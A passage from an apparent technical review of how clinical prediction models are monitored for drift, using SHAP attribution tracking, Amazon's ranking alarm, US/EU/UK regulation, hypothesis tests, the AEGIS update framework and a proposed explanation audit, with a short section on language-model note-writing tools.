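The nearest equivalent is a non-medical study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), in which people acted as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They saw each model's predictions and attributions, then decided whether to recommend it for sale. Some of the models were defective, but the testers failed to identify these from the attributions and mainly judged the models by whether their predictions were correct.

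## Explanations tracked over time in hospital records

When researchers plant a fault as a test, they know what changed and when. They rarely know this with real hospital records, because patients, treatments and record-keeping often change at the same time.

### Southampton's emergency department in early 2020

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) followed a model's SHAP values through the arrival of COVID-19 in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. They used 82,402 adult attendances at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department in England, from April 2019 to April 2020. Their boosted trees predicted at triage, when staff sort patients by urgency, whether the hospital would admit each patient. The inputs included age, mode of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and conditions recorded at earlier visits. After training, the model stayed locked:

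| Attendances | Number | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40,309 | |
| Later, before the national lockdown | 37,367 | 0.856 (0.852–0.859) |
| From the lockdown on 23 March 2020 | 4,726 | 0.826 (0.814–0.837) |

Duckworth and colleagues computed SHAP values for both test groups and charted the weekly averages. Three inputs became more important before and during the lockdown: respiration rate, mode of arrival, and the "triage discriminator", a field that describes the complaint in more detail. Meanwhile, the weekly AUROC showed no statistically clear decline in the first weeks of March. The researchers conclude that tracking SHAP values could prompt a team to retrain a model before its performance falls significantly.

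The SHAP values may only appear to change before the AUROC because weekly AUROC estimates are noisy. The lockdown group covers five and a half weeks, and its confidence interval extends about 0.012 either side of the estimate. For a single week, the margin would be roughly 0.017 to 0.027, depending on how busy the department was. The model's true AUROC could therefore have fallen by 0.015 in early March without a visible drop in the chart. An average of SHAP values over the same patients is usually much less noisy, so it can appear to change first even if both changes began on the same day. An early warning is also less useful here than for most clinical models, because the department knows within hours whether it has admitted a patient.

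Respiration rate's importance had already peaked once, in December 2019. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that this reflected the flu season, and that hospitals could use the chart as an early sign of viral illness in the community. As a warning about the model, the December peak would have been a false alarm, because the AUROC stayed stable until the pandemic. Only one of the two peaks came before a loss of accuracy, and two peaks are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. If patients attended at a steady rate, the training data would have ended around early October, so the model was probably not trained on any winter data. The test period contains only one winter, which is not enough to show whether a December peak is normal.

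The study also set no alarm threshold. It charted only the three inputs that gained the most importance and the three that lost the most, and picking the largest changes from a long list will show some movement even in an ordinary month. A fairer test would fix the inputs and the threshold in advance, then count the alarms over several uneventful years.

Simpler charts also showed changes. Fewer patients walked in, a larger share of patients needed admission, and staff recorded vital signs for a much larger share of patients. The increase in recording could explain much of the rise in respiration rate's importance. If, for example, its average SHAP magnitude is 0.3 when staff record it and 0.1 when they don't, then raising the share of patients with a recorded value from 60% to 80% raises the overall average from 0.22 to 0.26. That is an 18% increase, although the model treats every recorded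 value as before. A count of missing values would reveal the same change and its cause.

SHAP was more useful in drawing attention to the triage discriminator. The record system had no COVID-19 category at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put telling symptoms, such as very low oxygen levels, in the discriminator field. The fields were still full, so a count of missing values would not have revealed the change. Duckworth and colleagues found the reason by comparing how often staff used each category before and during the pandemic. The hospital later added a COVID-19 category, which the locked model would have treated as missing information, much as the Mayo Clinic's model stopped receiving troponin results when the laboratory code changed.

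The fall in AUROC may also partly reflect a change in the patients rather than a worse model. For example, a hospital might see 100 patients: 50 with minor injuries and a 5% chance of admission, 30 with a 30% chance and 20 with a 70% chance. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk has an AUROC of 0.83. If half of the patients with minor injuries stay at home, the AUROC drops to 0.81 because there are fewer easy cases, even though the model still gives every patient the right risk. Something similar may have happened in Southampton, where attendances for wounds and head injuries fell and the extra errors were false alarms among patients whom the hospital discharged. Average precision, another common measure of accuracy, rose during the same weeks because admissions had become more common.

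### Turning SHAP values into shares

Duckworth and colleagues did not chart raw SHAP values over time. They normalised them, so that each attendance's values add up to one. For input *j* and patient *i*, the normalised value is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_k|\phi_{ik}|}$$

They did this because SHAP magnitudes rose along with the admission rate, which would have made most inputs look more important. (Strictly, a locked model's SHAP magnitudes depend on its predictions, not on the admission rate itself.)

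Normalising can change the ranking by itself. Here are the three patients from the additive lactate model again:

| Patient | Lactate, magnitude | Age, magnitude | Lactate, share | Age, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 17% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% | 44% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.37 | 46% | 54% |

Lactate ranks first by average magnitude, but age does by average share. The difference comes from patient C, whose modest SHAP value for age counts as a 100% share because nothing else contributed to her score. So the hospital's top input might have changed from lactate to age only because the hospital changed its dashboard's formula.

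Shares also have to add up to 100%, so one input's share can't rise unless another's falls. If patient A's lactate rises from 4 to 6 mmol/L, its SHAP value doubles to 2.0 and age's share falls from 17% to 9%, even though her age still adds 0.2 to her log-odds. In Southampton, the shares of the two complaint fields and the number of existing conditions fell as respiration rate's share rose, and part of that fall may have occurred only because shares must total 100%. This probably doesn't fully explain the fall for the complaint fields, because they also lost importance when the team compared average SHAP magnitudes before and during the pandemic.

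A chart of shares also doesn't show changes in scale. If all of a patient's SHAP values double, her score moves twice as far from the average, but every share stays the same. A team that charts shares therefore needs to chart the average prediction alongside them.

### Stable explanations of a weak model

Duckworth and colleagues also propose using SHAP to diagnose why a model's performance has dropped. They write that if performance deteriorates while the normalised SHAP values show no significant change, this is "directly indicative of concept drift". Concept drift on its own does leave a locked model's attributions unchanged, but other changes can also reduce accuracy without moving the SHAP averages, so this pattern doesn't establish concept drift.

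Suppose the true log-odds of deterioration include an extra 0.3 for older patients with high lactate, and the additive lactate model omits this term. Old age and high lactate then start to occur together more often, although the hospital sees as many old patients and as many patients with high lactate as before. Each input's SHAP values keep the same distribution, but the model's predictions get worse because it now underestimates the risk for more patients. The relation between the inputs and the outcome has not changed. A real change in SHAP values can also look like stability if the sample is too small for the difference to reach significance.

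The rule does not resolve the Southampton case, where the SHAP values and the AUROC both changed. The pandemic probably caused concept drift as well as data drift, since hospitals were changing how they decided whom to admit. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they cannot formally detect concept drift.

A more recent study shows that stable explanations can reveal little about accuracy. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026), in *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, predicted how much patients with acute infections would improve during a hospital stay in Mongolia. They trained boosted trees on admissions from 2022 and 2023, then applied the locked model to 1,612 patients from 2024. The SHAP rankings for the two periods had a rank correlation of 0.991. The average ranks they report imply at least 11 inputs, and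 swapping two adjacent inputs in a list of 11 would give the same correlation.

The model's predictions were poor. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur measured them with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The model scored between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the table. A separate model that distinguished only between improvement and no improvement had an AUROC of 0.512, but this figure is very uncertain because the test data contained only about ten patients without improvement.

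Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur say the model is not ready for clinical use. They also interpret the stable ranking as evidence that the model captures lasting relationships in the data. This is harder to accept, because a locked model applied to similar patients will produce similar SHAP values even if what it has learned is useless. The top-ranked input was the patient's condition on admission, which is part of the definition of the outcome. A patient who arrives in mild condition has no room to improve on the four-point scale, so this input would rank high in almost any model of these data.

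Another of their results points to a possible problem with the next two inputs, the month of admission and the patient's age. They calculated permutation importance, which, unlike SHAP, uses the true outcomes, and the two measures disagreed, notably on these inputs. Some of the permutation values were negative, meaning that the model did better when the input was shuffled among patients. Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur mention correlated inputs or instability as possible reasons. If the negative values do belong to month and age, the model was relying heavily on two inputs that made its predictions worse, and the SHAP ranking accurately reflected that reliance in both periods.

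### Explaining the error instead of the prediction

Applying SHAP to the model's loss can distinguish an input that the model uses from one that helps. With the squared error as the loss, and *y* as the true outcome, the payoff for a set of known inputs *S* becomes

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x_S,X_{\bar S}))^2\bigr]$$

A negative value means that the input reduced the error for this patient, and a positive value means that it increased the error.

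Take a hypothetical model of how long a heart procedure lasts. It predicts 120 minutes in general and adds 60 if the procedure is an ablation for atrial fibrillation. The single background patient had a different procedure and otherwise looks the same. Two patients have an ablation, one before and one after the hospital buys faster equipment:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Actual duration, minutes | 170 | 130 |
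| Squared error without the ablation input | 2,500 | 100 |
| Squared error with it | 100 | 2,500 |
| Attribution of the loss | −2,400 | +2,400 |
| Ordinary SHAP value, minutes | +60 | +60 |

The ordinary SHAP value is the same for both patients, but the attribution of the loss changes sign because the extra hour that used to correct the prediction now makes it worse.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tracked explanations over time in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals between 2012 and 2016, with 2,185 inputs. The outcome was the time the patient spent in the room, as they define it in their 2019 preprint. They trained boosted trees on the first year of data and ran the unchanged model on the next three years to imitate a deployment.

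Lundberg and colleagues planted one fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. The model's overall error did not noticeably change, because few procedures took place in those rooms. But the charted values for the room 6 input went from negative to positive when the swap began. They note that a check on the inputs would miss such a swap if staff used both rooms equally often. Ordinary SHAP averages could miss it for the same reason.

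The other two problems were already in the records. Early in the simulated deployment, the input for general anaesthesia briefly increased the model's error. The team traced this to one hospital, where a configuration fault had broken the link that filled in the anaesthesia type automatically, leaving the field blank for some procedures. Counting blank fields might also have caught this problem.

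The slow decline of the atrial fibrillation input reflected a real change in practice. The hospital had begun using a catheter that freezes tissue, which is faster than burning it point by point. Better sensors had also sped up the burning method, and specialised technologists had shortened the preparation. These procedures now took less time than they had in the model's training data, which is a form of concept drift.

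All three examples are persuasive, but Lundberg and colleagues don't report how many of the other charts raised false alarms. With 2,185 inputs and a significance level of 0.05, a team should expect about 109 false alarms when nothing has changed. The atrial fibrillation result would remain significant after any reasonable correction for multiple testing, since its p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ is still only about 10⁻¹⁵ when multiplied by 2,185. Faults that affect fewer procedures might not stand out so clearly.

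The formula includes *y*, so a team can't do the calculation until it has outcomes, and once it has them it can also use simpler tools. For example, it could chart the average difference between predicted and actual duration for ablations alone, which would show that the predictions had become not only worse but too long. However, someone would have to think of looking at ablations, and by attributing the loss a team can systematically search thousands of inputs for a place to look.

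### When outcomes are rare

Deaths after surgery are a harder case than procedure lengths because there are so few of them.

*Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* covers 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between January 2012 and March 2019, of whom 6,258 died in hospital. The study compared EuroSCORE II, the established risk score, with models trained on the same 18 variables. It trained the models on the earlier 70% of the records and tested them without updates on the later 30%. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.834, against about 0.818 for EuroSCORE II. The study also examined how the importance of the variables changed over time.

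*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, whose monthly SHAP charts were discussed earlier, went further by setting out to relate changes in performance, variable importance and the data to one another, according to the published *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*. This is the right comparison for an explanation audit because it tests whether the explanations and the accuracy change together.

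There were about 72 deaths a month in the whole country, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a model's accuracy month by month. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.83 based on 72 deaths has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, nearly four times the gap between boosted trees and EuroSCORE II. A single hospital with 1,000 operations a year would have about 28 deaths, and even its annual AUROC would be uncertain by about 0.09. A hospital would therefore struggle to find out from its own records whether shifts in SHAP values usually come before a loss of accuracy. It would have to pool data with other hospitals or use a more common outcome, such as complications.

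EuroSCORE II's published weights stay fixed, so its importance chart is free of the variation that refitting a model for each period would add.

### Comparing hospitals instead of years

Refitting also matters for the acute kidney injury study, which provided the most encouraging evidence for a link between explanations and accuracy. In *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained boosted trees on records from one US health system to predict whether an inpatient would develop a kidney injury within 48 hours. They then tested the model at five other systems. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* counts six test sites, including the system that supplied the training data.

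At each of the five sites, the team compared the unchanged original model with a version refitted on local data. For moderate to severe injury, the original had an AUROC of 0.81 on later patients at its home site and between 0.68 and 0.80 elsewhere. Refitting generally helped, and at one site it raised the AUROC for any kidney injury from 0.71 to 0.83.

The differences in importance come from comparing the refitted models with one another, so they don't show how the locked model's explanations changed when it moved to a new hospital. Refitting alone could account for some of these differences, and Song and colleagues don't report how much the rankings vary between refits at a single hospital. Some of the differences probably do reflect differences between the hospitals, because creatinine, age and body mass index were important everywhere, while many drugs and laboratory tests mattered at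 only one or two sites.

One of these differences came from how the sites coded a drug. Exposure to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys, was the second most important input in the original model. The other five sites recorded the drug at a different level of detail, and the code the model used did not occur at any of them, so the locked model lost one of its main inputs at all five. An auditor could find this problem before running the model by checking that each important code exists in the new hospital's records.

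The haemoglobin results show why the direction of an effect should be interpreted cautiously. In versions of the model without the standard kidney tests, higher haemoglobin was associated with higher risk at one site and lower risk at another. The paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which site was which. Song and colleagues think the sites may have differed because one recorded systematically higher haemoglobin levels among patients with moderate to severe injury.

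What best predicted the loss of accuracy was a comparison of inputs. Song and colleagues calculated an adjusted maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two sets of patients are in their recorded inputs. Using the 13 most important inputs in the original model, its correlation with the drop in AUROC was 0.95. They fitted the line

$$\text{drop in AUROC}=-0.018+0.344\times\text{discrepancy}$$

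A discrepancy of 0.1 therefore predicts a drop of about 0.016, from 0.81 to 0.79. The paper's example gives 0.77 because it omits the −0.018 and rounds loosely.

A correlation of 0.95 is less impressive with only five hospitals, particularly since the team chose the number of inputs, 13, that gave the best result. With more inputs, the correlation settled at 0.91. It also exceeded 0.9 for 16 of 18 further models trained at different sites or with different methods, although these used the same six health systems. These results support a useful but limited role for feature importance in choosing which inputs to compare. The comparison itself requires neither explanations nor outcomes from the new hospital.

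Differences between hospitals may also be a poor guide to changes within one. At the home site, the original model was trained on admissions through 2016. Its AUROC for moderate to severe injury was 0.84 on other patients from those years and 0.81 on patients from 2017 and 2018. Explaining that locked model's predictions for both groups, against the same background data, would be much closer to an explanation audit than comparing six refitted models.

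## Monitoring practice and regulation

Hospitals can use existing software to compare attributions over time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, includes an alarm for changes in attributions in SageMaker Model Monitor, a general service for tracking prediction models in use.

### Amazon's ranking alarm

The alarm compares the ranking of a model's inputs in the training data with their ranking in live data. It scores the match with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that originally rated search results. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula, which for *m* inputs is

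$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m}a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the input in place *i* of the training ranking, *f*′<sub>i</sub> is the input in place *i* of the live ranking, and *a* is an input's attribution in the training data. First place gets full weight, second place 63% and third place 50%. Identical rankings score 1, and a score below 0.90 triggers an alert.

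AWS illustrates this with a hypothetical college admissions model. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade average and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, so the order has reversed. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.70 × 0.50, or about 0.72. The denominator is 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.50, or about 1.04. The score is 0.69, well below the threshold.

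The same formula gives these scores for other changes:

| Change from the training ranking | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions model, order reversed | 0.69 | Yes |
| Admissions model, top two inputs swap | 0.93 | No |
| Admissions model, every attribution falls by 90% | 1.00 | No |
| Lactate model, age overtakes lactate | 0.93 | No |
| Ten inputs of similar importance, first falls to last | 0.97 | No |

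The alarm would therefore not have flagged the change that puzzled the hospital's data team. In a model with two inputs that swap ranks, it triggers only if the attribution of the input ranked lower in training was less than about 62% of the other's at that time.

The bottom row assumes training attributions that fall in equal steps from 0.15 to 0.06. If the top-ranked input's laboratory feed failed and its live attribution dropped to zero, the other nine inputs would each move up one place, and the score would barely change. The Mayo Clinic's troponin fault could have gone unnoticed in the same way. The third row scores 1 because the formula uses the live attributions only to rank the inputs, so changes in their size that preserve the ranking don't affect the score.

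This tolerance does prevent some false alarms. When four nearly tied inputs reversed their order in the earlier rerun example, the rank correlation was 0 but the NDCG was 0.98. A team could keep that advantage and catch the changes that NDCG misses by also charting each input's average magnitude.

AWS treats an alert as a reason to examine the model more closely, and names a change in the live data as a possible cause. It decided to close Model Monitor to new customers from 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

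The monitoring platforms that hospitals buy may not track feature attributions such as SHAP values. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes how Inova Health in Virginia and Mount Sinai in New York use a platform from the company Signal 1. Inova has about 70 AI features in use and adds a dozen or more each month, and Mount Sinai has over 100. The platform's standard measures cover performance, fairness and safety, depending on the type of tool, but not feature attributions. Inova's chief AI officer estimates that these measures meet about 95% of a typical application's monitoring needs. A team monitoring so many tools would need a strong reason to add SHAP charts for each one.

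### What US, EU and UK rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers plan updates through a predetermined change control plan. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) lists its three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might allow quarterly retraining as long as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model detects) stays above a stated minimum on a fixed test set.

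The FDA's system for reporting adverse events is less suited to detecting gradual decline in a model's performance. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 reports on AI devices and pointed out that data drift and concept drift do not count as adverse events. A model can therefore get slowly worse without causing an event that the system records.

Explanations have a role in US law because some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition concerns a clinician's understanding of a single recommendation, so a developer could meet it without comparing explanations over time.

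In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires developers to monitor devices on the market and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices:

- Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output.
- Article 43(4) lets developers make changes that they specified in advance without a new conformity assessment.
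- Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but this right covers a separate list of uses. The list includes emergency patient triage, so a model like Southampton's might qualify.

The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

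UK rules also require surveillance after a device goes on sale. However, software in the lowest risk class needs no outside approval, so nobody independent checks its developer's monitoring. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) on 10 September. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that the commission's 44 recommendations include continuous monitoring after approval, the power to withdraw products that stop working well, and penalties for developers whose products fall short. The government would have to turn these proposals into rules.

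None of these US, EU or UK rules requires a developer to show that a model's attributions stay stable. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) notes that the National Health Service's two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, do not define interpretability for AI.

Gigiu, an independent researcher and nurse, proposes filling this gap by using explanations at five points in a product's life. For example, SHAP summaries would go into the hazard log before release, and later monitoring would check whether explanations had drifted from the logic clinicians originally approved. Drift would prompt a review or retraining. The proposal has the practical advantage of using safety documents that hospitals must keep anyway. But its only worked example is a simulated sepsis system, and Gigiu gives no evidence about how often such drift would coincide with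 worse predictions.

### The case for checking performance instead

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to give clinicians reliable support for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation on data from the developer's own hospital and elsewhere, because it tests directly whether a model works, while explanations provide indirect evidence. They also warn against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

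They mainly target the explanation shown beside one patient's score, whereas an audit compares thousands of explanations to look for change. Averages over many patients can be much steadier than individual values, but only comparisons with outcomes can show whether the scores are right.

Hospitals often lack those comparisons. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. So a hospital may know little about how well a device works even when it first arrives.

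Treatment can also make later outcomes misleading, since a prevented crisis looks like a false alert. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without extra treatment and staff prevent half of those crises, only 20 deteriorate, even though the model's predictions are no worse.

This is a sound objection to a simple accuracy chart, but it doesn't make SHAP a substitute. The same result, with only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorating, could also occur if the treatment did nothing and lactate had become a worse guide to deterioration. The locked model gives the same patients the same SHAP values in both cases, so those values don't show whether the treatment worked or the model's predictions got worse. A record of who received which treatment would be more useful.

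When outcomes take a long time to observe, Dolin and colleagues suggest using earlier substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They also suggest choosing which cases experts label so that a small number of labels is more informative. Both approaches produce evidence about whether the predictions were right, but both have risks. For example, a substitute can become less closely related to the outcome over time.

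### Monitoring as hypothesis tests

In the 2025 proposal by Dolin and colleagues, the tests for data change ask whether the distribution of inputs, or of inputs and outcomes together, has changed since launch. The tests for performance loss ask whether the model performs worse. If *M*<sub>0</sub> is its performance at launch, *M*<sub>1</sub> its performance now and τ the largest acceptable loss, the main performance test compares

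$$H_0:\;M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1:\;M_0-M_1>\tau$$

Clinical judgement sets τ, which avoids the problem of tiny changes becoming significant in a large database. None of these tests needs feature attributions.

The test starts from the assumption that the model is still acceptable, which matters when labels are scarce. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, measured on 500 patients in each period, and the largest acceptable loss is 5 points. The observed loss is only 3 points, so the test raises no alarm. But the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the loss is 6.9 points, so the team cannot rule out an unacceptable loss.

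Dolin and colleagues describe the test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance. A test for that purpose should instead presume an unacceptable loss of performance unless the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test does this by passing a model only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable loss. With 500 patients per period, the model in this example would fail. With 5,000, it would pass, because the upper limit would be 4.2 points. A hospital could reasonably use the first kind of test to trigger an investigation and a non-inferiority test to approve an update.

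Another of their tests checks for problems in particular groups of patients. It marks each prediction as right or wrong, then compares the joint distribution of inputs and correctness between the two periods. This can detect more frequent errors in a small group even when average accuracy hasn't changed. However, a new mix of patients also changes the joint distribution, even if the model is as accurate as before for every kind of patient, so an alarm doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate for any group.

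Dolin and colleagues also cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, so either kind of test would be an improvement for most tools.

### AEGIS and its simulated updates

AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, turns this kind of monitoring into fixed rules for approving updates. According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site, *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October 2026. Farhad Abtahi, the corresponding author, told the site that most AI medical devices are locked after approval and that any improvement requires retraining and validation.

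AEGIS tests each new version on a fixed "golden" set of patients that the developers never use for training. The result is approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. Separately, it checks the version already in use on the latest batch of patients and raises an alarm if that version performs too poorly or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted. An alarm about the current version can coincide with a decision on the new one, so a hospital might learn that its current model is failing and that the replacement is no better.

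Afdideh and colleagues tried this on public intensive care records from the United States, with a random forest that identified patients who had sepsis. The golden set contained 4,067 patients. Updates 1 to 5 added ordinary patients from the same hospital, and later ones included planted problems. The preprint of March 2026 gives these results:

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
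|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, first model | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
| 5 | Ordinary patients | 0.753 | 0.929 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Ordinary patients | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Ordinary patients | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

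Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.

The rules stopped the version trained on corrupted data, but some of the other decisions are harder to defend. Version 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the first model's, and the limit was 0.015. Version 8 was 0.026 below, so under the same rules it should also have gone to review, but the table lists it as approved.

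Version 9 had a false positive rate of 14.4%, more than twice the first model's 6.7%. It still passed because it was compared with the first model only on sensitivity, and the minimum specificity was 0.60. Hospital staff would notice an update that doubled the number of false alerts.

The limit of 0.015 is also narrow. If 8.8% of the golden set were sepsis cases, as in the first training set, it contained about 360 of them, and a change of 0.015 in sensitivity amounts to five or six patients. Sensitivity had already varied by 0.030 across the first six versions, all trained on ordinary data from one hospital, so ordinary retraining alone could trigger a review.

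Afdideh and colleagues conclude that AEGIS consistently detected drift before performance fell. But in their main example, version 8, the model already in use failed on the same 100 extreme records that revealed the drift. The replacement's sensitivity stayed above the minimum because 100 records are a tiny part of its training data. This example shows that the alarm works independently of the approval decision, which is useful, but not that it gives early warning.

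SHAP has a minor role in AEGIS. The framework uses it to calculate the top inputs' share of total importance, and no reported decision depended on this score. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that a fall in the score could trigger conditional approval because it would indicate that the model's reasoning had shifted. The score would miss many such shifts. It would not change if age and lactate swapped their average SHAP values, or if three irrelevant inputs replaced the top three at the same values.

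A second experiment, on outlining brain tumours in scans, shows a drawback of relying on one fixed golden set, which here contained only scans taken after treatment. Performance was measured by the Dice score, which rates the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's from 0 to 1. When the later updates added scans from before surgery, the score on the golden set fell from 0.742 to between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected five versions in a row. But scores were 0.90 or higher on most of the incoming batches of pre-surgery scans. Whether the rejections were right depends on which patients the hospital will treat.

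### An audit that separates the causes

An explanation audit can use a fixed set of patients, an idea taken from AEGIS, to find the source of a change in attributions. At launch, the team stores the model, a sample of patient records, the background data, the random seeds, the software versions and the resulting SHAP values.

The audit begins by comparing the model file's current checksum with the one from launch. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the two checksums match, the model's parameters have not changed. The team should also check the files that prepare the data and set the alarm threshold. The model file's checksum does not cover the software that runs the model, so that software could still have changed. Saving the same parameters in a new format changes the checksum, so a mismatch can be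 harmless.

The team then makes up to three comparisons, all with the stored background data and settings:

| Model | Patients | Likely source of a change in SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version, run again today | Stored | Software or estimation error |
| Updated version | Stored | The update |
| Version now in use | Recent | The patients or the data feed |

The second comparison is unnecessary for a locked model. If the model has been updated, the team cannot interpret the result well until it knows how much SHAP values vary between ordinary refits of the original model (see "Explanations after retraining on similar data").

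Suppose the hospital whose top input changed from lactate to age had updated its model during the year. Rerunning the launch version on the stored patients reproduces the original averages, 0.50 for lactate and 0.37 for age, so the software did not cause the change. The updated version gives averages of 0.44 and 0.41 for the same patients. Lactate still ranks first, and refits of the original model often differ by that much.

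On recent patients, the updated version gives 0.36 for lactate and still 0.41 for age. The change in ranking therefore comes from the patients or the feed. A count of missing values shows that 18% of lactate results are no longer arriving. The software replaces them with the background average, which makes their SHAP value zero and explains the drop in the lactate figure from 0.44 to 0.36 (0.44 × 0.82). The team should repair the feed before it considers retraining the model.

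If the feed had been intact, the team would have compared the distribution of lactate values with last year's and then checked predictions against outcomes for the affected patients. It would also need to check outcomes when SHAP values are stable, because concept drift does not change those values.

Researchers have tested parts of this design:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Verify the model by checksum | Ordinary software practice, with no test as part of a clinical explanation audit |
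| Fix the background data and sampling settings | Repeated explanations of clinical models show that both affect the results |
| Replay stored patients through new versions | AEGIS did this for performance in simulation, but not for individual SHAP values |
| Measure ordinary retraining variation | Retrospective refits of clinical models |
| Confirm alarms against inputs | Used in hospitals, including the Mayo Clinic and Clalit |
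| Confirm alarms against outcomes | Retrospective studies, often with few outcomes |

No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence on a clinical model in use. The first comparisons can be quick because they need no new outcome data, but a hospital that bought its model from a company may be unable to refit it. It would then have to ask the developer for the range of SHAP values across refits, along with the checksum.

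The brain tumour experiment suggests keeping one set of patient records from launch, so that later results can be compared with those at launch, and a second set that the team renews on a fixed schedule to test new kinds of patients.

Afdideh and colleagues also propose keeping earlier versions of a model running in the background and comparing their predictions with those of the current one. They intend this mainly to detect deliberately corrupted training data and have not tested it. Auditors could also use disagreements between versions to find the patients whose explanations are most worth comparing.

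### Language-model systems

This design does not transfer easily to systems built on language models, such as software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Their input is free text, so they have no fixed list of features, such as lactate and age, to average across patients. Their output is also text, so an analyst has to choose which word or statement to explain. If the software can write two different notes from the same recording, the team would first have to measure that variation. A hospital that uses the model through another company's servers also cannot calculate the model's checksum.

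The monitoring that developers have described checks the notes that AI systems write. TORTUS, which makes one such system, reported on its own tests in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company says there is no established way to detect when such a product drifts from its intended purpose. Detection depends largely on clinicians, who must review every note.

TORTUS tested an additional filter that looks for statements the consultation does not support. The filter reduced the share of text segments that went beyond the product's intended purpose from 2.9% to 1.3% in real use and from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations. The company also measures how much of each final note is correct (precision) and how much of the relevant information it includes (recall). Signal 1's platform similarly checks whether generated text is complete and supported by its source.

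Gigiu suggests that the safety file include displays of the words a model attends to and summaries of its stated reasoning, but presents no test of either. A stated reason is more text from the same model and may not describe how it produced the note. Dolin and colleagues leave language models out of their framework and list variable output and invented statements among the unsolved problems in monitoring.
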